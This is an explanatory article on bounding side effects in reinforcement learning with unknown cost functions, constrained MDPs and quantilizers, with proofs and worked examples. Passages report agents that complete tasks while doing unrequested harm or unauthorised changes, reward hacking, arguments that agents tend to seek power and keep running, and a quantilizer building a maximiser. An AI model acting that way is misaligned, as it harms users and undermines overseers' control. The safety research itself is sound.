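# Unknown cost functions for bounding side effects in reinforcement learning

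## Side effects and the idea of an unknown cost

In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a numerical reward, and a decision-making program called the *agent* learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. A *side effect* is a change the agent causes that the reward neither requires nor measures. Some side effects are harmless and a few are welcome, but an agent can also collect full reward while doing damage that nobody thought to include in the reward. One formal approach assumes that every action has a cost, a number measuring the harm that the reward leaves out, and limits the total cost the agent may incur. Nobody knows these costs, so research on unknown cost functions studies what a designer can still guarantee or find out without knowing them.

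Such damage is easy to produce in current systems. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (language models that can run commands on a computer) 150 benign programming tasks, each with a hidden test for one particular harm. In an example task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and does not append the same material twice if it runs again. The agent prevents the repetition by emptying the source file. On average, the agents completed 95.1% of the tasks, but only 37.0% without the harm. The benchmark includes only tasks on which some earlier agent had both succeeded and done the harm, so the 37.0% does not estimate how often agents avoid harm in ordinary work. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 models attempted 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, also with traps built in. Among the runs that reached the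 user's goal, 12.8% also made a change that the user had not authorised, or 4.1% where the request was unambiguous. These percentages count runs with unauthorised changes and do not measure how much harm the changes caused.

### A box, a vase and a reward

The standard example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A designer wants a robot to move a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

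The usual mathematical model of such a task is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). A *state* specifies where the robot and the box are at one moment and whether the vase is standing. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as step left. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, and "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. The reward r(s, a) is a number for taking action a in state s. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Many versions multiply the reward at time t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count less.

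Suppose that delivery earns 50 points and each step loses one, the scale that *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) used for a set of small simulated rooms. The short route takes four steps and goes through the vase, while the long route takes ten and goes around it. Without discounting, the short route earns 46 points and the long one 40. The robot therefore breaks the vase to gain six points, which is the best policy for the reward it has rather than a malfunction.

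The points for delivery and steps make up the *proxy reward*, which the designer wrote down and the agent optimises. The proxy only approximates the *true utility*, which is what the designer or the people affected actually want, including an unbroken vase. The same mismatch can have much more serious consequences. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

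### Limits and prices

A *cost function* c(s, a) assigns to each state and action a non-negative number measuring harm that the proxy reward leaves out. Pretend for a moment that somebody knows it: breaking the vase costs 10, and everything else costs nothing. The designer can then pose a *constrained MDP*, a framework that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999:

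maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε

Here E is the expected value under the agent's policy, and ε is the *cost budget*, the maximum expected cost the agent may incur.

With ε = 0 the limit is *hard*. Costs are never negative, so the average can be zero only if every trip has zero cost, and the robot must always go the long way. A positive ε gives a *soft* limit. If ε is 2.5, the robot may take the short route on a quarter of its trips, which brings its expected cost to 2.5 and its expected reward to 41.5. The best policy here chooses the route at random, and the optimal policy in any constrained MDP with finitely many states and actions may likewise have to randomise.

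Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a soft limit, which caps only the average cost, allows actions that cost far more than ε if the agent seldom takes them. An accident costing 10,000 fits inside the budget of 2.5 if it happens on one trip in 4,000. Where a single violation does lasting damage, engineers may impose the limit at every time step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque on a robot's joints, where exceeding the maximum even once can ruin the hardware.

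A common way to solve a constrained MDP is to move the constraint into the reward. The agent trains on

r(s, a) − λ c(s, a)

where the *multiplier* λ is a number no smaller than zero. In the room with the vase, the short route is now worth 46 − 10λ and the long route still 40. Below λ = 0.6 the robot goes through the vase, and above it the robot goes round. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as a price, and the arithmetic bears them out. One more unit of budget would let the robot take the short route on a further tenth of its trips, for a gain of 0.6 points.

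*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) sets out a method that spares the designer from guessing λ. The agent trains on the penalised reward while a parallel procedure raises λ when the agent exceeds its budget and lowers it when there is slack. Under standard conditions, the constrained problem and its penalised form have the same optimal value. However, the two routes tie at λ = 0.6, so the budget is still needed to determine that the robot should take the short one a quarter of the time.

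### Why nobody can write the cost down

The 10 in this example is arbitrary. As Amodei and colleagues note, a designer who had thought of the vase could have put a penalty for breaking it directly into the reward. They worry about the many other "vases", such as the electrical socket the robot might short out or the wall it might damage. A harm that nobody thought of has a cost of zero in the cost function, so no budget, however strict, forbids it.

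Familiar harms are also hard to specify. Cars should keep their distance, but when a car merges onto a highway, the right gap depends on speed, traffic and weather, as Liu and colleagues note. The agent's model of the world may also lack the relevant detail. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, simulated a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. The robot's model of the room did not include the rug. Forbidding bad actions one at a time hardly reduced the damage, because when a person disapproved of an action, the robot could replace it with another that was just as bad or worse. The damage fell somewhat once the robot learned to generalise from the disapprovals.

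A quantity can be unknown and still have an exact definition. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, gave one in a post of 28 September 2015, which LessWrong's *Quantilization* page lists among its readings. Let V be the true utility. The cost of an action a is

c(a) = max{ 0, E[V(do nothing)] − E[V(a)] }

The cost of an action is how far it leaves expected true utility below that of doing nothing, or zero if it leaves things no worse. Suppose a delivered box is worth 10 to the household, the longer wait on the long route is worth −1, and the vase is worth 30. Doing nothing scores 0. The short route, which breaks the vase, scores 10 − 30 = −20, so its cost is 20. The long route scores 10 − 1 = 9, so its cost is 0.

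Taylor's cost is a net figure for the whole action. If the vase is worth only 4, the short route scores 6 and has zero cost, even though it breaks the vase. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) instead writes true performance as the explicit reward plus an unknown "implicit reward". If the explicit reward covers the delivery and the wait, the broken vase appears as −4 in the implicit reward, however useful the delivery was. A cap on Taylor's cost therefore protects people from ending up worse off than if the robot had stayed still, but it may allow damage that the action's benefits outweigh.

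In another respect, her definition is broader than the term "side effect" suggests. Amodei and colleagues separate side effects from *reward hacking*, in which the agent finds a trick that scores well but defeats the purpose, as when a cleaning robot covers up a mess instead of removing it. Taylor's formula does not separate the two, because it assigns a cost to any route to an outcome worse than inaction. Whether inaction is the right point of comparison is a separate question. The formula does not provide a way to compute c, because c depends on V, which the designer failed to write down.

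### Bounding the cost or estimating it

Carey observes that if the implicit reward could be anything, no strategy can guarantee good performance. Any solution therefore needs further information, and the literature has two main candidates for what that could be.

One way to bound an unknown cost is to start from behaviour that people already trust. Suppose a robot must carry boxes across a room, and the designer uses the way members of the household do it as a *base distribution*, meaning a distribution over actions with a low average cost. If they break a vase on one trip in a thousand, and the robot chooses no way of crossing more than ten times as often as they do, it breaks a vase on at most one trip in a hundred. The same factor of ten applies to shorted sockets and to harms that nobody has a name for, because the argument doesn't depend on what the cost is. Quantilizers, agents that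 choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of a base distribution, work on this principle, and MIRI cites the factor of ten for one that draws from the top tenth. For sequences of decisions, a trusted *base policy* serves the same purpose. The bound is relative to the household's behaviour, so if the household is careless, the robot may be up to ten times as careless. The rule also prevents the robot from ever using a clever route that no person would take.

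The alternative is to estimate the cost from evidence about people and use the estimate in the constrained MDP. The evidence may be demonstrations, answers to questions, ratings or warnings. If people carrying boxes keep walking six steps further than necessary, something on the short route presumably matters to them, and *constraint inference* is the attempt to work out what. Liu and colleagues warn that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, and methods in this field usually assume that the reward is known and solve only for the constraint. With a good estimate, the robot would not have to copy people and could take a route no one had tried, as long as nothing of value stood on it. If the estimate misses the vase, the robot has no reason to avoid breaking it.

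Developers can combine conservatism with preference learning, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists a version of each among its remedies for a misspecified reward. The conservative remedy is already common with language models, which developers often keep close to their pretrained versions during later reinforcement learning. With preference learning, the agent would keep learning what people want while it works, so that less depends on the designer's initial reward.

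### What can count as evidence

The case for the conservative strategy rests mainly on proofs. Unlike an experiment, a proof covers every cost function that meets its assumptions, including those describing harms nobody has imagined. However, it cannot establish that the assumptions hold in a particular room, for instance that the household is careful.

In a simulated experiment, the researchers invent the cost and hide it from the agent. Leike and colleagues gave each of their rooms a visible reward and a hidden performance score. In one room the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the hidden score drops by 5 if the box ends up against a wall and by 10 if it ends up in a corner, where nobody can push it back. The two standard learning agents they tested became good at the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden score, which they had no means of guessing. The hidden tests in *VeriHarm-Bench*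 apply the same idea to real software. Such experiments give exact counts and can expose a gap between a theorem and a trained program. Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks. They did best on a hopping robot, where no guarantee applied, and somewhat worse than plain imitation at video pinball, where a guarantee did apply. Two possible causes are that the trained agents saw only samples of the base distribution and that they only approximated the quantilizer in the theorem. The weakness of simulation is that researchers choose the penalties, such as the 5 and the 10, so a method can score well without reflecting how people would weigh the same events.

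To learn which side effects people tolerate, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein surveyed online workers about mild mishaps and analysed 180 valid responses for each of two settings. About 77% would tolerate a household robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor. For a self-driving car, about 88% would tolerate a bumpy ride over potholes, but only 57% would tolerate hard braking at stop signs. Tolerance varied with the severity of the event and from person to person, so a single cost function for everyone is a simplification. The respondents were judging events described in a questionnaire, and their percentages do not translate into a cost that a robot could use. In the study's simulations, the researchers themselves set the penalty for knocking over a vase at 5.

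## Proofs for a single decision: bounding every possible cost at once

The simplest proofs concern an agent that makes one choice, knows the expected proxy reward of every available action, and has a base distribution for comparison. They require no surveys or invented penalties. In 2015 Taylor showed that an agent called a quantilizer gets the most expected proxy reward possible while keeping every possible cost within a fixed multiple of what the base distribution would incur.

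### Sampling from the best fraction

Each action a has probability base(a) under the base distribution and expected proxy reward U(a). A *q-quantilizer*, where q is a number between 0 and 1, ranks the actions by U and selects from the top until the selected actions have a combined base probability of q. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. This makes each selected action 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, except that the last one may fit only in part, in which case it gets whatever probability is left.

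Suppose the household in the room with the vase takes the long route on 95% of trips, which earns a proxy reward of 40. On 4.9% of trips somebody squeezes past the vase, which earns 43, and on 0.1% somebody walks straight through and breaks it, which earns 46. A 0.1-quantilizer makes the two rarer choices ten times as common, so it breaks the vase on 1% of trips, squeezes past on 49% and takes the long route on 50%. Its expected reward is about 41.5, compared with 40.2 for the household and 46 for a maximiser, which breaks the vase every time.

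With q = 1 the agent imitates the household. As q shrinks it behaves more like a maximiser, and in this room it breaks the vase on every trip once q reaches 0.001. MIRI presents the idea as a formal version of *satisficing*, which means looking for a good enough action instead of the best one.

### The conservative cost constraint

Let P(a) be the probability that the agent chooses action a. Taylor's *conservative cost constraint* requires that, for every cost function c with no negative values,

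Σₐ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ base(a) c(a)

The left side is the agent's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of an action drawn from the base distribution. Nobody could check infinitely many cost functions one at a time. Fortunately the constraint is equivalent to a simple cap on each action:

P(a) ≤ base(a)/q for every action a

The caps are sufficient for the constraint to hold under any cost function c. Since c(a) is never negative, multiplying both sides of the cap by it gives P(a)c(a) ≤ base(a)c(a)/q. Summing over all actions gives the constraint.

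The caps are also necessary. Suppose the agent exceeds the cap on some action a*, so that P(a*) > base(a*)/q. Consider a cost function that is 1 at a* and 0 everywhere else. The agent's expected cost is P(a*) and the base distribution's is base(a*), so the agent's cost is more than 1/q times the base cost, which violates the constraint. If people never choose a*, its cap is zero and the agent may never choose it either.

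The agent with the highest expected proxy reward under these caps fills them in order, starting with the best-scoring action. Otherwise, some better-scoring action would have room under its cap while a worse-scoring one had some probability, and moving probability from the worse to the better would raise the expected reward. Each cap is 1/q times the action's base probability, so the agent's probabilities add up to 1 when the actions used have a combined base probability of q. This agent is the quantilizer, and any agent with a higher expected proxy reward must break the constraint for at least one cost function.

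A small example shows that the bound can be met exactly. Suppose there are 100 equally likely actions, one with a cost of 100 and the rest with no cost, so the average cost under the base distribution is 1. If the harmful action also has the highest proxy reward, a maximiser always chooses it and incurs a cost of 100. A 0.1-quantilizer picks evenly among the top ten actions, so it chooses the harmful one a tenth of the time and has an expected cost of 10. If the harmful action ranked eleventh, both agents would incur no cost.

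The quantilizer's advantage over the maximiser depends on how concentrated the cost is, and is greatest against a rare, extreme harm that happens to score well. If instead each of the ten best-scoring actions has a cost of 10 and the other 90 have none, the base average is still 1, but the quantilizer and the maximiser both incur a cost of 10 every time.

The theorem also bounds probabilities, because a cost function can equal 1 when an event happens and 0 when it does not. If one in a million human choices leads to some disaster, at most one in 10,000 of a 0.01-quantilizer's choices does.

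### A proxy that is accurate on average

Taylor also arrived at quantilizers by starting from Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. A proxy reward may track the true utility well for the actions people ordinarily take but badly for the few actions with extreme scores.

Suppose that the proxy U and the true utility V differ by at most k on average over the base distribution:

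E_base |U(a) − V(a)| ≤ k

The designer wants the agent with the best guaranteed value of V, whatever V turns out to be. The worst case is an opponent who sees the agent's probabilities and then chooses V to do as much damage as this error allowance permits. The opponent would never set V above U anywhere, because that would use up the allowance and help the agent. So U − V is never negative, which makes it a cost function, and its average over the base distribution is at most k.

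The opponent does best by loading the whole error onto one action, namely the one whose probability the agent has raised most in relation to the base distribution. If the agent has made it 1/q times as likely, the expected loss is k/q. The designer can therefore rank agents by

E_P[U] − k/q

Among all agents whose largest increase is 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest expected U, so the best agent overall is a quantilizer with a suitable q. If even that quantilizer's guarantee is below the value of doing nothing, the agent should do nothing. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* adapts the idea to repeated decisions and describes the base distribution as defining the domain in which the proxy is well behaved.

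### Adequate demonstrations and the choice of q

Carey generalized the problem to the *robust reward problem*. True performance is again the explicit reward U(a) plus an implicit reward I(a), which can be any function from a given set. Human demonstrations supply the base distribution, and they are *k-adequate* if their average implicit reward is at least −k. The idea is that a good teacher may leave something out of the stated reward, but must then show it in the demonstrations.

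Suppose for now that the implicit reward is never positive, so that the explicit reward can only overstate performance. Then −I is a cost whose average in the demonstrations is at most k. By the cost constraint, a quantilizer's average is at most k/q, which gives

expected performance ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q

where Q is the quantilizer's distribution over actions. Lowering q raises the first term, since the agent becomes more selective, but it also raises the possible hidden loss. The best q depends on how much proxy reward the agent gains by being selective.

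If the proxy reward of demonstrated actions is spread evenly between 0 and 10, the top fraction q averages 10 − 5q, and the guarantee is 10 − 5q − k/q. The guarantee is highest at q = √(k/5), where its slope, −5 + k/q², is zero. With k = 0.1, the best q is about 0.14 and the guarantee is about 8.6, compared with 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 for imitation (q = 1).

| Hidden loss k in the demonstrations | Best q | Quantilizer's guarantee | Imitation's guarantee |
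|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 9.86 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 8.59 | 4.90 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 5.53 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

By k = 5, the best quantilizer is plain imitation. Imitation is also best whenever the proxy reward is the same for every action, because departing from the demonstrations then can't increase it. If the range of actions is continuous and k is positive, the guarantee falls without limit as q approaches zero. With a finite list of actions, it stops falling once q is so small that the agent always picks the action with the highest proxy reward. For 100 equally likely actions, that happens at q = 0.01, where the hidden loss can be 100k.

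The calculation is sensitive to k. Suppose a designer believes that k is 0.1 and sets q at 0.14. If k is actually 1, the guarantee is about 2.2, while imitation would have guaranteed 4. If k is actually 2, the quantilizer's guarantee is about −4.9. With q at 0.14, any error in k changes the guarantee by about seven times the size of the error.

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes measuring the proxy's reliability and deriving q from it. In the usual recipe, the designer picks q to keep the cost tolerable, but the post objects that the designer knows neither the cost function nor how much cost would be too much. A designer could set aside some human-labelled examples during training, compare the learned proxy with the labels, and use standard statistics to get an upper limit on the proxy's average error. Such limits can be loose. The post cites a theoretical limit of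 about 16% on the error of a program that recognises handwritten digits, whose real error was about 1.8%. A loose limit overestimates k, which reduces performance somewhat, but the guarantee still holds.

It is harder to ensure that the labels reflect the true utility. If people cannot recognise a harm in the examples, their labels will agree with a proxy that misses it, and the measured error will be too low. *MONA* (2025), which lists quantilization among the remedies for reward hacking, similarly argues that it is difficult to judge how strongly to limit an agent's optimisation, especially when the overseer cannot detect reward hacking as it happens. In a discussion of *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, its author doubts that useful limits on the hidden cost exist.

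### When the proxy also misses benefits

So far the implicit reward could only be zero or negative, but people's behaviour often has unrecorded benefits too. Suppose that on one trip in fifty, a member of the household carrying a box makes a detour to turn off a stove left on, a hidden benefit of 50. Every other trip scuffs the floor slightly, a hidden loss of 1. The average implicit reward is 0.02 × 50 − 0.98 × 1 = 0.02, which is above zero, so the demonstrations are adequate with k = 0.

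The detours are slow and rank last by proxy reward, so a 0.1-quantilizer never makes them. It scuffs the floor on every trip, for an average hidden loss of 1, although the formula with k = 0 gives an upper bound of 0. The formula fails because benefits offset losses in a single average, and the quantilizer keeps only the losses.

A repair is possible if the designer knows some ceiling b that the implicit reward never exceeds. The shortfall b − I(a) is never negative, so it can take the place of the cost. Its average in the demonstrations is at most b + k, and the quantilizer's is at most (b + k)/q. Carey's version of Taylor's theorem follows:

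expected performance ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − b(1 − q)/q

For any fixed ceiling, a quantilizer with the right q still has the best guarantee of any strategy, but that guarantee may be very weak. With the stove's ceiling of 50 and q = 0.1, the last term is −450, because the theorem must also cover much worse arrangements than this household's.

Quantilization no longer gives the best guarantee when the implicit reward has no ceiling. Carey first considers the case where the reward has a floor, −L. A maximiser is then guaranteed the highest available U minus L, and an imitator is guaranteed the average U minus k. The best possible guarantee is the larger of these two. With the proxy spread evenly from 0 to 10, k = 0.1 and L = 3, maximising guarantees 7, the 0.14-quantilizer about 6.3, and imitating 4.9. If L is 6, maximising guarantees only 4, so imitation is better.

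The quantilizer loses because it never takes the low-scoring actions. An opponent can assign a huge hidden benefit to one of those actions and the full loss L to every action the quantilizer takes, while the demonstrations remain k-adequate. The quantilizer then suffers the same hidden loss as the maximiser and collects less proxy reward. This is possible because the implicit reward has no upper bound. If it had to lie between −3 and 0, the quantilizer would keep its guarantee of 8.6.

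If there is neither a floor nor a ceiling, only exact imitation is safe. Any other strategy S chooses some action a⁺ more often than the demonstrators do and some action a⁻ less often. Take any positive number α and assign a⁺ a hidden reward of −α/base(a⁺) and a⁻ a hidden reward of α/base(a⁻). In the demonstrations these cancel, so k = 0. For the agent they add up to

α [ S(a⁻)/base(a⁻) − S(a⁺)/base(a⁺) ]

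The bracket is negative because its first ratio is below 1 and its second is above 1. An opponent can therefore make the loss arbitrarily large by choosing a large enough α, so an agent that departs even slightly from imitation has no guarantee.

A ceiling of zero is plausible for a narrow task whose reward already includes every possible benefit, such as Carey's video pinball task, but much less plausible for open-ended work. MIRI reports that quantilizers also behave poorly when ordinary human actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, as they might if small choices set off large chains of consequences.

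### Penalties for unusual actions

Other methods also combine optimisation with imitation, often by adding a term to the reward for staying close to human behaviour. For example, an agent might choose the single action with the highest value of

U(a) + λ log base(a)

where λ is the weight on imitation. The logarithm is very negative for rare actions, so the agent needs a good reason to choose one. But whichever action wins, the agent chooses it with probability 1, which makes it 1/base(a) times as likely as before. In the example with 100 equally likely actions, the added term is the same for all of them. The agent takes the harmful action every time and incurs the full cost of 100, however large λ is.

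As Carey notes, an agent that settles on one action has no limit on its loss when the actions form a continuum, such as every possible angle of a steering wheel. Each exact angle has a base probability of zero, so the ratio of the agent's probability to the base probability is infinite. The same applies to any weighted sum of imitation and optimisation that leads the agent to choose a single best action. The guarantee therefore requires the agent to randomise.

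A penalty can produce random choices if it applies to the agent's whole distribution. The usual version, common in training language models, charges the agent for its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base distribution, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The best distribution under this penalty is proportional to

base(a) · exp(U(a)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. For a proxy spread evenly from 0 to 10 and β = 1, no action becomes more than about ten times as likely, and the expected proxy reward is 9.0. A 0.1-quantilizer has the same worst-case factor and earns 9.5.

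A rare action with a high score is more dangerous. Suppose that once in a million times people choose an action that scores 10, and otherwise they choose actions that score 0. With β = 0.5, the penalised agent takes the rare action 99.8% of the time, nearly a million times as often as people do. A 0.1-quantilizer takes it once in 100,000 times.

An even simpler method, *best-of-N*, draws N candidates from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. It makes no action more than N times as likely as the base distribution does, since it can only choose an action that appears among the N draws. Best-of-N therefore satisfies Taylor's constraint with q = 1/N. For the evenly spread proxy, best-of-ten scores about 9.1, a little less than the 0.1-quantilizer.

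Better information about the proxy changes which method is best. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed how to choose among a language model's responses using an imperfect reward model, whose quality they measured by its average squared error, ε², over the base distribution. Limiting the average squared error restricts large errors much more tightly than limiting the average error to k. For a q-quantilizer, the worst expected error becomes ε/√q instead of k/q. If ε and k are both 0.1 and q is 0.01, the limit is 1 instead of 10.

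Under this assumption, Huang and colleagues proved that for some problems the loss from best-of-N grows in proportion to √N once N is large. They also gave a rule whose guarantee is within a constant factor of the best possible. Like a quantilizer, their rule ignores every response below a threshold score. Above the threshold, it raises a response's probability in proportion to how far the score exceeds the threshold, whereas a quantilizer raises all the probabilities equally. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, and the new rule avoided the fall.

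A reader's comment on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* argues that almost any sensible way of restraining an optimiser is optimal for some worst-case problem. Quantilizers are the right choice when a designer knows only an average error, or an average cost, over trusted behaviour. The case for using them therefore depends on whether that is all the designer knows.

### Objections

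In some tasks, every high-scoring action may be harmful. If the ten best of 100 actions each cost 10, no quantilizer can score well without doing damage, and raising q above 0.1 only mixes in mediocre actions. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is of little use. The agent can do nothing when its guarantee falls below zero. Designers can also choose tasks for which a safe and successful action probably exists. For example, they might ask for one paperclip, cap the reward at one, and leave wire and simple tools within reach. People can see a harmless way to do that job, and there are presumably many similar ways. Choosing tasks this way relies on the designers' foresight, though a task this modest requires little of it.

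A deeper objection concerns the base distribution, from which the agent takes the best fraction q of actions. Suppose this distribution covers all computer programs, with each bit chosen by a coin toss. A program of n bits then has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. If q is no larger than this, every program in the quantilizer's top fraction scores at least as well as the best n-bit program, so the agent pursues the proxy at least as effectively as a maximiser restricted to programs of that length. Since almost all random programs are useless, the designer would need a tiny q to get any work done, and a short program may be enough to do something catastrophic.

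*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) reached a related conclusion by counting goals. In one example, Pac-Man can die at once or survive to eat either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes have different values, there are six ways to rank them, and dying comes first in only two. A quantilizer that gives the outcomes equal base probability and takes the top third therefore survives under four of the six rankings. Turner and Tadepalli show that many kinds of agent, including quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, favour the larger set of options under most goals. They worry that, for the same reason, capable agents would tend to keep themselves running and gain power.

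Both arguments depend on a base distribution that gives weight to every possible strategy. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* instead proposes a distribution of human actions, with q set by the known reliability of the proxy. If people seize control of some resource in one case in a billion, a 0.01-quantilizer does so in at most one in ten million. This answers both arguments as long as a designer can obtain such a distribution and does not need a very small q.

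In the discussion of *explained simply quantilizers*, a reader worried that a superintelligent agent could fill the top group with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action. The reply was that the agent selects from samples of a distribution learned from people or another trusted source, so it cannot make an action more common by inventing variations of it.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions whether this leaves much of an advantage. A language model trained on human writing is a natural base distribution, and an agent could approximate a quantilizer by sampling many answers and returning the best. Taking the best thousandth amounts to halving the field about ten times and requires roughly a thousand samples. The post argues that any gain in power over the underlying model brings a matching loss of safety. A reply points out that quantilizers are supposed to be safer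 than maximisers, and that nobody claimed they were safer than the model they sample from. The theorem is consistent with both points, since a quantilizer's cost can rise to 1/q times the base cost but no higher.

Sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles gives no better protection than sampling from the top 10%, even though it excludes the highest scores, which may be the most suspicious. A reader of *explained simply quantilizers* suggested such a change and was told that the lower band would usually contain bad actions too. The proof supports that reply. Each action in the band still becomes ten times as likely, so an opponent can assign the cost to one of them and do just as much damage. If proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the change also lowers the agent's average score from 9.5 to 9.0.

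Discarding the highest-scoring options makes sense when the designer knows more about where the proxy goes wrong. In the toy examples of *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, the agent has a range of estimates for the utility of each policy and a different kind of limit on their reliability. The best distribution sometimes leaves out the highest-scoring policies because their estimates are too noisy. A designer who knew exactly how the errors were distributed could calculate the expected true utility of every action and take the best one without randomizing.

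A last objection, which applies to satisficing agents in general, is that an agent that only has to do well enough could build a maximiser and let it take over. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will seldom do this if the base distribution gives such delegation a low probability. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* nevertheless warns that a quantilizer which modifies itself or builds a successor might produce a maximiser. The risk depends on how often people hand decisions to optimising software. If they do so on one task in ten, the theorem allows a 0.1-quantilizer to do it every time.

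## Proofs for long sequences of decisions

A household robot makes thousands of choices, and some kinds of damage result from several of them together. Taylor's theorem covers this case if the designer treats a whole sequence of choices as a single action and the agent quantilizes over sequences. An agent that quantilizes each choice separately is much easier to build, but its guarantee weakens with every step. MIRI mentions poor behaviour in repeated games as a known problem with quantilizers.

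### How the factors multiply

Suppose an agent makes n decisions in a row and acts as a q-quantilizer in each. It can make any single action up to 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, so it can make a particular sequence of n actions up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely. If all the cost lies in that one sequence, the agent's expected cost rises by the same factor. With q = 0.1, the factor is ten for one decision and ten billion for ten decisions.

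Taylor illustrates the problem with two games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the base distribution picks the number uniformly. An agent that quantilizes each game separately with q = 1/8 always names two numbers between 0.875 and 1. The base distribution does so with probability 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64. If only such pairs are costly, the agent's expected cost is 64 times the base distribution's.

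An agent that quantilizes the two games together ranks pairs of numbers by their sum and picks from the top eighth, the pairs that sum to at least 1.5. Each of these pairs becomes eight times as likely as before. These include all the costly pairs, so the expected cost is eight times the base cost.

The joint agent earns 1.67 on average and the separate agent 1.875, compared with 1 for the base distribution. However, a joint quantilizer with q = 1/64 would earn 1.88 with the same worst-case factor of 64 as the separate agent, so choosing separately earns no extra reward at that level of risk.

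Over long sequences, joint protection leaves little room to improve any single action because the guarantee must cover every conceivable pattern of actions. In 100 rounds of the same game, a joint 0.1-quantilizer earns about 55 points, compared with 50 for the base distribution and 95 for an agent that 0.1-quantilizes every round. If the agent has to choose separately in each round and still keep the overall factor at ten, it needs q ≈ 0.977 per round and earns about 51 points.

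### Costs that add up

The factor 1/q returns if the total cost is a sum with one term for each decision:

c(a₁, …, aₙ) = c₁(a₁) + … + cₙ(aₙ)

The one-shot theorem bounds the agent's expected cost in each decision by 1/q times the base cost of that decision. The expected total cost is the sum of these expected costs, so it is at most 1/q times the base total. Broken vases fit the assumption, because the number broken over many trips is the sum of the numbers broken on each.

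Taylor's share-trading example shows how the assumption that costs are additive can fail. Every minute, a program buys or sells one share of Google, and the base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. Suppose the trades encode the source code of a hostile AI. No single trade does any harm, and each is only twice as likely as under the coin toss. If costs were additive, the trader would be at most twice as costly as the coin. But the full harmful sequence is 2^1,000,000 times as likely as it would be under coin tosses.

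Taylor points out that a program that quantilized each trade by its expected profit would have no incentive to write this code. The example shows only that the additive constraint permits a trader that writes it. Taylor left open whether an intermediate constraint would allow separate quantilization and still rule out the coded message.

Many everyday patterns are easier to handle. One box left in a hallway does no harm, but ten may block the exit. If the state in the robot's model includes the number of boxes, "exit blocked" can have its own cost, which adds up for as long as the exit stays blocked. The assumption is then about what information the state includes.

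### Quantilizing in a Markov decision process

Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, completed an extension of quantilizers to MDPs with finitely many states and actions, in which the unknown cost is a penalty on states. It relies on a policy's *occupancy measure*, the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state:

μ_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If each state s has a reward R(s), the policy's average reward is Σₛ μ_π(s) R(s).

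Let P(s) be the unknown penalty, which is never negative and whose average under the base policy is at most 1:

Σₛ μ_base(s) P(s) ≤ 1

A number η converts the penalty into units of reward, so the base policy's average hidden loss is at most η. It has the same role as k in Carey's analysis of demonstrations. The designer wants the policy with the highest guaranteed value of

Σₛ μ_π(s) [R(s) − η P(s)]

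whatever P turns out to be. Kosoy calls such a policy *quantilal*.

The worst penalty is easy to find. For any state that the base policy visits, μ_π(s) equals μ_base(s) times the ratio μ_π(s)/μ_base(s). Replacing every ratio by the largest one gives

Σₛ μ_π(s) P(s) ≤ maxₛ [μ_π(s)/μ_base(s)] × Σₛ μ_base(s) P(s) ≤ maxₛ [μ_π(s)/μ_base(s)]

An opponent can reach this limit by putting the whole penalty on the state with the largest ratio. The designer should therefore maximise

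Σₛ μ_π(s) R(s) − η maxₛ [μ_π(s)/μ_base(s)]

Suppose the base policy spends 1% of its time beside the vase and the agent spends 5%, and this ratio is no larger in any other state. A penalty of 100 in that state averages 1 under the base policy and 5 under the agent's policy, so the agent loses 5η. If the agent visits a state that the base policy never enters, the opponent can put an unlimited penalty there, and the guarantee is minus infinity.

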